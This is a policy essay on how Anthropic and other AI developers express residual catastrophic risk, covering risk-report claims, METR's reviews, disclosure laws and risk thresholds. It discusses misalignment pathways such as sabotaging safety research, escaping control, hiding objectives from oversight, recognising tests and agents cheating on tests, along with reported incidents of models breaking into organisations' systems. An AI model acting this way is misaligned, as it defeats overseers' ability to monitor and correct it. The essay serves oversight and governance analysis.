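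Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could do serious damage. It could hold back effort on safety research or deliberately undermine it. It could help later misaligned models by planting flaws in code or in training data. It could escape from the company's control, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

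Risk, in Anthropic's definition, is the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The company sets aside misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, and harm by routes outside the eight, and argues separately that both are small. It then divides what remains into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (it would appear across a broad range of inputs) and unknown misalignment that is context-dependent (it would appear only in particular situations). For each one:

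expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Eight claims supply the values.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment exists unknown to Anthropic | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
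| 5 | Safeguards will limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards will limit catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The modelling of threats is sufficient | Yes |
| 8 | Risk from engineered misalignment | Low |

"Covert capabilities" are a model's abilities to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Claim 1 matters most because Anthropic often reasons that it has looked for serious hidden misalignment and found none, which is reassuring only if models are bad at hiding it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

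Anthropic defines misalignment carefully in its risk report but gives much less attention to the words it uses to rate risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the report, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium".

### One branch with numbers

In Claim 3 of its risk report, Anthropic calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but it bases this on four weaker sub-claims. It judges such misalignment unlikely based on its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current models' alignment, and somewhat unlikely based on the way it trained the current models and on experiments in which it deliberately made models misaligned.

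Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each judgement started from 50–50. If the four lines of evidence are independent, their odds multiply:

0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018, or a probability of about 2%

So four modest judgements can add up to a strong one. But if they all depend on one assumption, they may add almost nothing to each other, and the probability could stay near 20%. Claim 1 is such an assumption, at least for the argument from earlier models.

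If "somewhat likely" in Claim 6 means that safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm, the other 40% gets through, which leaves between 0.8% and 8%. The harm term for this branch doesn't seem to have a rating. The estimate stays at 0.8% to 8% if every case of such misalignment would lead to catastrophe without safeguards, but falls to 0.008% to 0.08% if only one case in 100 would.

Anthropic's wording could therefore mean a probability anywhere from about 1 in 12,500 to about 1 in 12. The company may have much smaller numbers in mind, but a regulator can't tell. Even a risk of 1 in 12,500 per year would be eight times the British nuclear regulator's limit for an accident that kills 100 or more people.

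### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic raised its rating to "low" because it had become less certain, not because it had calculated a higher risk. Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

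Anthropic's decision was cautious, but the company used a likelihood word to report a loss of confidence. The American intelligence rules are meant to prevent this kind of confusion. An official who hears "low, up from very low" will naturally think that catastrophe has become more probable, when Anthropic mostly meant that it knew less than it had thought. In Lohn's terms, the Plausibility of catastrophe had gone up, though the Belief in it might not have changed.

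Mowshowitz also noticed that the total risk couldn't have been rated "very low". It includes the risk from engineered misalignment, which Claim 8 rates as low, and a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz would have leaned towards "medium".

The incidents weakened the argument more than a one-step change suggests. Anthropic relies on being able to notice serious misbehaviour, but it did not notice the attacks until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the fourth incident, which the first search missed, took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In February the company rated that model's risk as very low without knowing about the incident. Staff found it in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of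 roughly 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic lists four limitations, which are open doubts in all but name:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.
- Their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.
- They might recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

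The first of these would invalidate Claim 1 and therefore much of the rest. A reader who reaches the limitations can work this out, but a busy official is more likely to see only the rating.

The list leaves out a weakness in Claim 7. Anthropic both chose the eight pathways and prepared for them, so its success against them is poor evidence about a ninth. Mowshowitz compares this to grading a student on questions the student has already seen. The pathways mostly involve a model that means to do harm, but much of the damage at OpenAI that summer came from agents trying to cheat on a test.

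Some press coverage confused the rating further. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) said the higher rating applied to "smaller hazards" rather than catastrophic ones such as biological weapons, when it actually applied to Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment.

### The other two threats

The fear about automated R&D is that AI could speed up its own development so much that nobody can keep up. Anthropic watches for AI to double the pace of AI progress, which it treats as an early warning and not as the catastrophe itself. The company admitted that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" for the harm that might follow. This is more useful to an official than another undefined "low" because it shows that the experts inside the company disagree.

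Anthropic gave one measurement that readers can follow over time, a test of whether models could find the causes of problems its own researchers had once solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and the company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. But it also said it was less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. And it revised its definitions of the R&D and biological weapons thresholds between the two reports. There may be good reasons for the changes, but by making them Anthropic gives up the advantage that nuclear regulators get from fixing their limits in advance.

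*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, reports an admission in the biological section that most coverage left out. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors who rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic reviewed them and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from its own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from exercises in which people were deliberately testing the model.

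The review found little sign of real misuse, but Anthropic changed its February verdict from "very low" to "low". This was right, because the verdict had assumed that the filters were on. Few companies publicly correct an old risk estimate when the error seems to have done little harm. The episode also shows that a safety argument can fail for a mundane reason that lists of AI dangers are unlikely to include.

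### What METR agreed with

METR reviewed the pilot in 2025 and a report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and has since reviewed parts of both full reports. In the later reviews, METR judged the rating and the argument differently.

| Review | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR on the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, R&D | Very low | Agrees | Inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Low | Agrees, as a best guess | "Far from adequate" to rule out misalignment confidently |
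| November 2026, R&D | Low | Agrees | The early warning threshold may already have been crossed |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from automated R&D as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains that this rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR thought the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if the 16 staff were a random sample and had all given reassuring answers, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed (at 95% confidence). METR's larger objection was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it replaced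 researchers altogether.

METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because, since the model's release, its own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. The February rating was therefore probably correct, but the evidence published at the time did not justify it. An official who read only that METR agreed would not have learned that the evidence was inadequate.

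In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also left them with a lower opinion of its monitoring than the published evidence would suggest.

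A low risk rating that depends on models' limited capability goes out of date as the models improve, and Anthropic is working hard to improve its models. A rating based on safeguards might last longer. If two developers report "low" risk for these different reasons, a regulator should worry much more about the next model from the developer that relies on limited capability.

By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, though METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. These findings are consistent, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, but Anthropic and METR assessed the threshold differently.

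### Who decides what the public sees

METR discloses the terms of each review, which have varied considerably. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that METR saw drafts with and without redactions, along with other material. Anthropic (2025) asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. In March 2026, METR (2026) again had the unredacted text, and it reviewed two versions because Anthropic revised the report during the review. The May review also came in an original and an updated version. METR advised people to read the original, which judged the report as METR had first received it. Someone who reads only an updated review may not learn that the company had to fix its argument during the review.

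Jurkovic and colleagues based their October 2026 review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers made only minor changes, which didn't alter any conclusions. Still, reviewers who know about a veto may soften a draft before anyone asks them to, and readers can't tell from a disclosure whether that happened.

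METR had much better access for its November work, but far more of the evidence was redacted. Alongside its review, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a real safety concern but also a commercial one, and outsiders can't judge how much each contributed to the decision. METR could at least disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where other experts might have disagreed.

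In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their publication of a risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Dario Amodei had promised this access in September and compared it to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thought the comparison was absurd. Bank supervisors work for a government and have legal powers, while METR is a charity that Anthropic can ask to leave.

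Gyges's other objections concern ties and resources. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. He and three others wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed.

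Gyges concedes that nobody can prove the RAND grant was meant for METR from the start, and calling Amodei's comparison a "malicious lie" goes well beyond the evidence. METR's reviews are also evidence against the idea that it is a captive reviewer. In them, METR called its host's survey inadequate and told the public that most of its best evidence was missing.

METR has accepted the headline rating in every full-report review described here, but that doesn't settle whether the ratings are right. A friendly reviewer might also criticise the details and leave the conclusion alone. A second reviewer without these ties, like Lewis's group in the nuclear case, could help show which explanation is right. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so.

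The objection about power is the hardest to answer. METR can publish a negative review without Anthropic being able to veto it, but it can't delay a release. Anthropic can also still end the arrangement, which would hurt METR far more than Anthropic.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers' public statements are harder to compare with Anthropic's because they often address something other than residual risk. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios. This reason concerns what the model might be able to do, while residual risk also depends on the safeguards and on who would use the model.

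OpenAI has also accepted outside scrutiny. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, the company answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers raised METR's confidence in the results. However, the answers came from OpenAI itself, so their reliability depends on how candid the company was.

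Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming is closer to a traditional safety case than most of these documents. It makes one claim about one model, which helped Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues identify exactly where its support was weak. Anthropic's reports are much broader, but any single point in them is harder to test.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between companies by an outside evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the danger of AI agents running out of control inside their own operations, over the same four weeks. Having one evaluator put the same question to all four avoids the problem that each company may mean something different by "low" risk. The report was a pilot and covered a single threat, so it can't replace the companies' own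 accounts of what risk remains.

Outsiders often can't check the figures that AI companies publish. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of the strongest test results in the company's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Simula found similar practices across the industry, and thought Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how it compared models and whether test questions had leaked into the models' training data.

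Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is too early to talk about audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Anthropic's August report is more structured than her account of the industry suggests, but it still sums up the risk as "low". METR agreed, but neither organization has published the odds it had in mind, so they may mean different things by "low", as Sherman Kent's colleagues did when they all agreed on "serious possibility".

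## What AI laws require developers to state about risk

No law requires Anthropic or METR to define "low" when they use it to describe a risk. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on what developers of the most powerful models must say about risk. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must also describe its risks to investors.

### The European Code of Practice

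The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms that such models could cause. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to do this. Companies that sign the Code face less paperwork and legal uncertainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

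Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on catastrophic risk, must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each one they agree to:

1. set criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable, normally as measurable tiers of model capability
2. estimate the probability and severity of the harm
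3. compare the risk with the criteria, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty
4. go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise add safeguards and start again
5. justify the decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Suppose a developer's tier begins at a score of 50% on a test of biological skills, and its new model scores 42%. If poor prompting could have lowered the score by ten points, the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. Under the Code, the margin could also reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is the closest any of these laws comes to addressing calibration. Anthropic, for example, would have reason to widen its margin because when it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low in February, it did not know about a hacking incident the month before.

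In the report, the company must explain its assumptions, compare the risk with and without safeguards, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. Russell Alexander asked a similar question about swine flu in 1976, and nobody answered it. If one of the conditions it described occurs, the company must update the report. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months regardless.

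The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets a summary at most, and only if publishing one would help people assess or reduce the risk.

The Code is much less strict about how to express a probability. Companies may give a range such as "X-Y%" or write "unlikely" without defining it. The acceptance tiers describe what a model can do, so nobody has to compare the estimated probability with a numerical limit. Companies choose their own tiers, whereas British regulators set the tolerable level of risk for nuclear operators.

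The Code is more demanding about dates. Each company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office could score these forecasts within a few years and learn which companies tend to misjudge when their models will reach a higher tier.

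### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Act also lets the Commission fine providers for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to formal requests for information. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

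The hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are the first test of these powers (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). In early December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' answers to its questions and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, including the internal tests in which the incidents happened (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If they are right, the Commission may have little power over models before their release, when some of the most worrying behaviour has appeared.

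Reporting requirements also depend on someone reading the reports. The independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case approved the work without reading the manufacturer's reports. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, even though they expected the chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

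- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law does not give a probability at which a risk becomes "material", so the developer must first decide what counts. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers both a cyberattack that injures 51 people and the extinction of humanity, so a developer could report a "low" catastrophic risk without revealing which it meant. The definition might not cover a gradual loss of control involving many AI systems over several years, because that would not be a single incident.

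Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can include these summaries in a system card. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

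Models that companies use only internally get less public scrutiny. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

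SB 53 also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The ban does not apply to a statement "made in good faith" that was "reasonable under the circumstances". Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers can be sued, for up to $1 million per violation. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

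New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same definition of catastrophic risk and a similar ban on misleading statements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains the differences. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, with broad power to write further rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the department must also agree to a developer's schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas California lets developers choose their own reasonable schedule.

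The original New York bill also banned misleading omissions from the documents it required, according to the National Law Review. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the amended law mentions neither this ban nor a good-faith exception, though the law may well contain such an exception, since it closely follows California's. Davis Wright Tremaine puts the fines at up to $3 million for repeat violations, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a limit of $1 million per violation.

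### Federal proposals

Congress could override both state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" and has called for federal law to replace them.

In autumn 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz called it a variation on the Frontier Act, another proposal, and doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, who had criticized Anthropic's letter to Congress, also objected that the bill seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. These arguments were about who should regulate AI and when they could intervene, not how developers should express risk. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their bans on misleading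 statements, developers would not have to say as much as they do now.

In September, AI executives signed a White House commitment that covers controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that a company would face no legal penalty for breaking it. The administration later moved towards incident reporting, from which officials should learn what has already gone wrong. Neither step appears to require a developer to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

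### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the form an American company uses to offer shares to the public for the first time. In it, the company must describe "risk factors" that could hurt the investment. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that these fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

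Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies developed and operated them without enough safeguards and oversight. It said the danger was greatest if people misused or weaponised the systems, or gave them a high degree of autonomy. Mills's summary included the quotation but omitted the conditions, much as headlines had with Coxon's testimony.

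Before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI pointed out that securities law is written as if the worst outcome were financial. It predicted that Anthropic would present the danger as a matter of regulation, reputation and liability. The prediction was mostly right. Anthropic did name the risk to humanity, but it repeatedly explained dangers in terms of what they "could" do to its business.

Anthropic was more open about its ability to detect problems. It told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Nolan (2026) quotes these passages in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* and notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys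 humanity at 10% to 25%.

| | Risk stated | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | "Low" | Misalignment in its own models up to 15 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's S-1 | "Could" | Advanced AI systems in general |
| Amodei's personal estimate | 10% to 25% | Destruction of humanity by AI |

All three could be true, because current models at one company can be fairly safe while future models across the industry are not. But an investor, a regulator and a voter who each saw only one row would get very different impressions of what Anthropic believes.

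In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal company. The filing's length doesn't resolve this complaint, because investors have to find the warning about the end of humanity among warnings about data centres and staff turnover. Haddon-Cave found the same fault in military safety cases.

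Anthropic worded one claim in its S-1 more carefully than before. It had told Congress that its hacking incidents were not best understood as evidence of misaligned goals, but in the S-1, according to Mills, it said only that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The newer claim is easier to defend, but its value depends on how thoroughly the company looked for such evidence.

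### Precision, vagueness or silence

None of these regimes requires a numerical probability of catastrophe, a range or a separate confidence level.

| Regime | Likelihood of catastrophe | Uncertainty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | An estimate, in numbers or words | A safety margin, with assumptions and uncertainties explained | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California | A summary of the company's assessment, in any form | No set requirement | Up to $1 million per violation |
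| New York, from 2027 | As in California | No set requirement | $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeats on one account |
| US securities law | No estimate needed | No set requirement | Lawsuits from investors and regulators |

The bans on misleading statements still let companies use vague wording. Suppose a developer's own experts put the chance of a catastrophe from its next model at 2%. A prosecutor who found that estimate would have a strong case if the company had published 0.1%, but a weak one if it had called the risk "low", because 2% might count as low. If the company had never asked its experts for a number, the prosecutor would have no estimate to find. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague words, and even to discourage staff from making estimates.

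Anthropic's system cards have called the risk from Fable 5 both "low" and "very low". A prosecutor would struggle to prove either rating false because neither term has a published definition.

In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant argued that the ban also gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers can't avoid the subject entirely, because they have to publish summaries of their assessments, but SB 53 doesn't require them to give an estimate in an interview or at a hearing. The company witnesses who gave the New York City Council no figure had this reason to be careful, though it may not have influenced them.

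Under securities law, investors can sue a company for leaving important facts out of its filing. This gives companies a good reason to list every danger, but not to say which are likely. A company can write that a harm "could" happen whether the chance is one in a million or one in four.

The framework rule in California's SB 53 creates a similar problem. A large developer can be liable for breaking its own published framework, so a specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to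 measure them. SB 53 did not cause this vagueness, since the frameworks were mostly voluntary when written, but it gives companies little reason to fix it.

Calvin complained that, alongside its main safety policy, Anthropic had written a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of its models. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. That may be true, but a company that faces fines for breaking its promises would also want to make as few of them legally binding as possible.

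Fines under state law are small relative to a large developer's revenue. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty, about every eight minutes. At that rate, an EU fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion, a far greater threat. A state fine would probably hurt a company more through publicity, or as evidence in an investor's lawsuit, than through the amount.

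The good-faith exception is a sensible part of California's law. In August, Anthropic raised its February rating of biological risk after learning that some of its filters had been off. Without the exception, publishing that correction could have meant admitting a violation, and other companies would have learned to keep quiet about their mistakes. The exception also protects an honest estimate that later looks wrong, if the company had reasonable grounds for it.

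Companies could still withhold honest numbers even if those numbers are protected. Regulators could make companies publish them by asking every developer the same question and requiring answers in the same form, so that no company could gain by using vaguer words than its competitors. New York's Department of Financial Services may already be able to do this under its rulemaking power.

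## How an AI safety case should state the risk that remains

A regulator that asks every developer the same question needs to know what a complete answer includes. It also needs a limit to compare the answer with, and no major jurisdiction has set one for AI.

### How much risk is too much

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare two kinds of limit. A capability threshold describes the abilities that would make a model too risky. A risk threshold states the unacceptable risk directly, such as a rise of more than a set number of percentage points in the chance that criminals will use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled, and suggest using them to set capability thresholds.

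*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a sample risk threshold of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The threshold specifies an event and a period but no amount of damage, so a brief local power cut would count as much as a national blackout. It is also lenient, since a 10% risk each year compounds to a 65% chance over ten years. By comparison, the limit for airliners is equivalent to one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

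AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that these thresholds show what harm is possible but often ignore what makes it likely, such as how many people want to cause it. They also find that developers often leave out a safety margin, and that many measure only the risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. If every developer is allowed to add 20% to the risk of the previous model, and each does, the risk will be about six times as high after ten releases, even though each release was within the limit.

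There is also no agreed way to add up different risks. A model could stay within separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control and still be too dangerous overall.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to turn several companies' limits into one shared minimum. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They estimate that a company with a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of what public release would allow to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public release would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

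They make clear that most of the inputs are their own guesses, so they don't use the dollar figure as a trigger for safeguards. Their lowest trigger is a model completing a 32-step simulated attack on a company network even once within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to propose any limit and identified what was missing, which is more useful to a regulator than an invented number.

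*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the public must set acceptable failure rates and that companies can't certify their own. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises an expert meeting where some participants doubted that aviation-style numbers would work for AI, because the technology keeps changing and data on past incidents is scarce. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. That precedent is a good reason to start discussing limits for AI now, though officials could easily oversell AI estimates as they did the early nuclear ones.

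### Who owns the remaining risk

Feakins and colleagues describe how safety engineers deal with residual risk. A company first tries to remove a hazard. If it can't, it makes the harm less likely or less severe and records what it did. A "risk owner" then either accepts the remaining risk or spends more to reduce it.

For example, a developer can't remove every trace of weapons-related biology from its training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests will still get through, so the developer adds another safeguard. The owner has to accept whatever gets past both, along with any side effects, such as a model that flatters its users because it learned to seek their approval.

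The routine works less well for extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of it would seem to make the severity infinite. They suggest the British test of gross disproportion, but no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so someone still has to set a limit.

Many AI companies haven't said who is responsible for the risk that remains. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who has the final say on major decisions, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

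### Evidence first or claims first

Cotra considers companies' safety claims too imprecise to audit, and wants companies and outside investigators to start by producing much more evidence about loss of control and publishing as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, which are hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a disaster but gain less from rapid development, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also tell whether an evaluator had been thorough or had gone easy on the company hosting it. METR tried to meet this standard in its report on the Hugging Face attack, though it didn't publish its prompts or code.

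Cotra is right that a precise claim is of little use without evidence. RobotCorp, the invented company in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, claims a chance below 1 in 10,000 that its AI coding agent will cause unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one injury or a loss above $10 million. RobotCorp allots half of the risk to human malice, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to scheming by the agent. But the paper lists among its open doubts that nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 figure. The split is also flawed, because harm through the company's products takes up the whole allowance for scheming and leaves none for an agent that attacks the company's own systems.

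Still, a reader can find these faults only because the claim is specific; "the risk is low" contains no arithmetic to check. A specific claim also helps investigators decide which evidence to collect, so companies shouldn't wait for better evidence before making one.

### Building a statement

Suppose a company called Calder wants to sell Calder-4, a model that writes and runs software for businesses. The company's draft safety case ends with "The risk is low." This is so vague that a regulator can do little except ask what it means.

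Calder first defines the harm as an incident in which Calder-4, acting without permission, causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The regulator can then tell which events count and compare the threshold with the one in law. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* supplies its own definition of "severe harm" because DeepMind left the term undefined. A company that doesn't define the term can also decide after an accident that the harm wasn't severe. Calder's threshold covers everything from 51 deaths to human extinction, so the company should add that it has no separate estimate for extinction.

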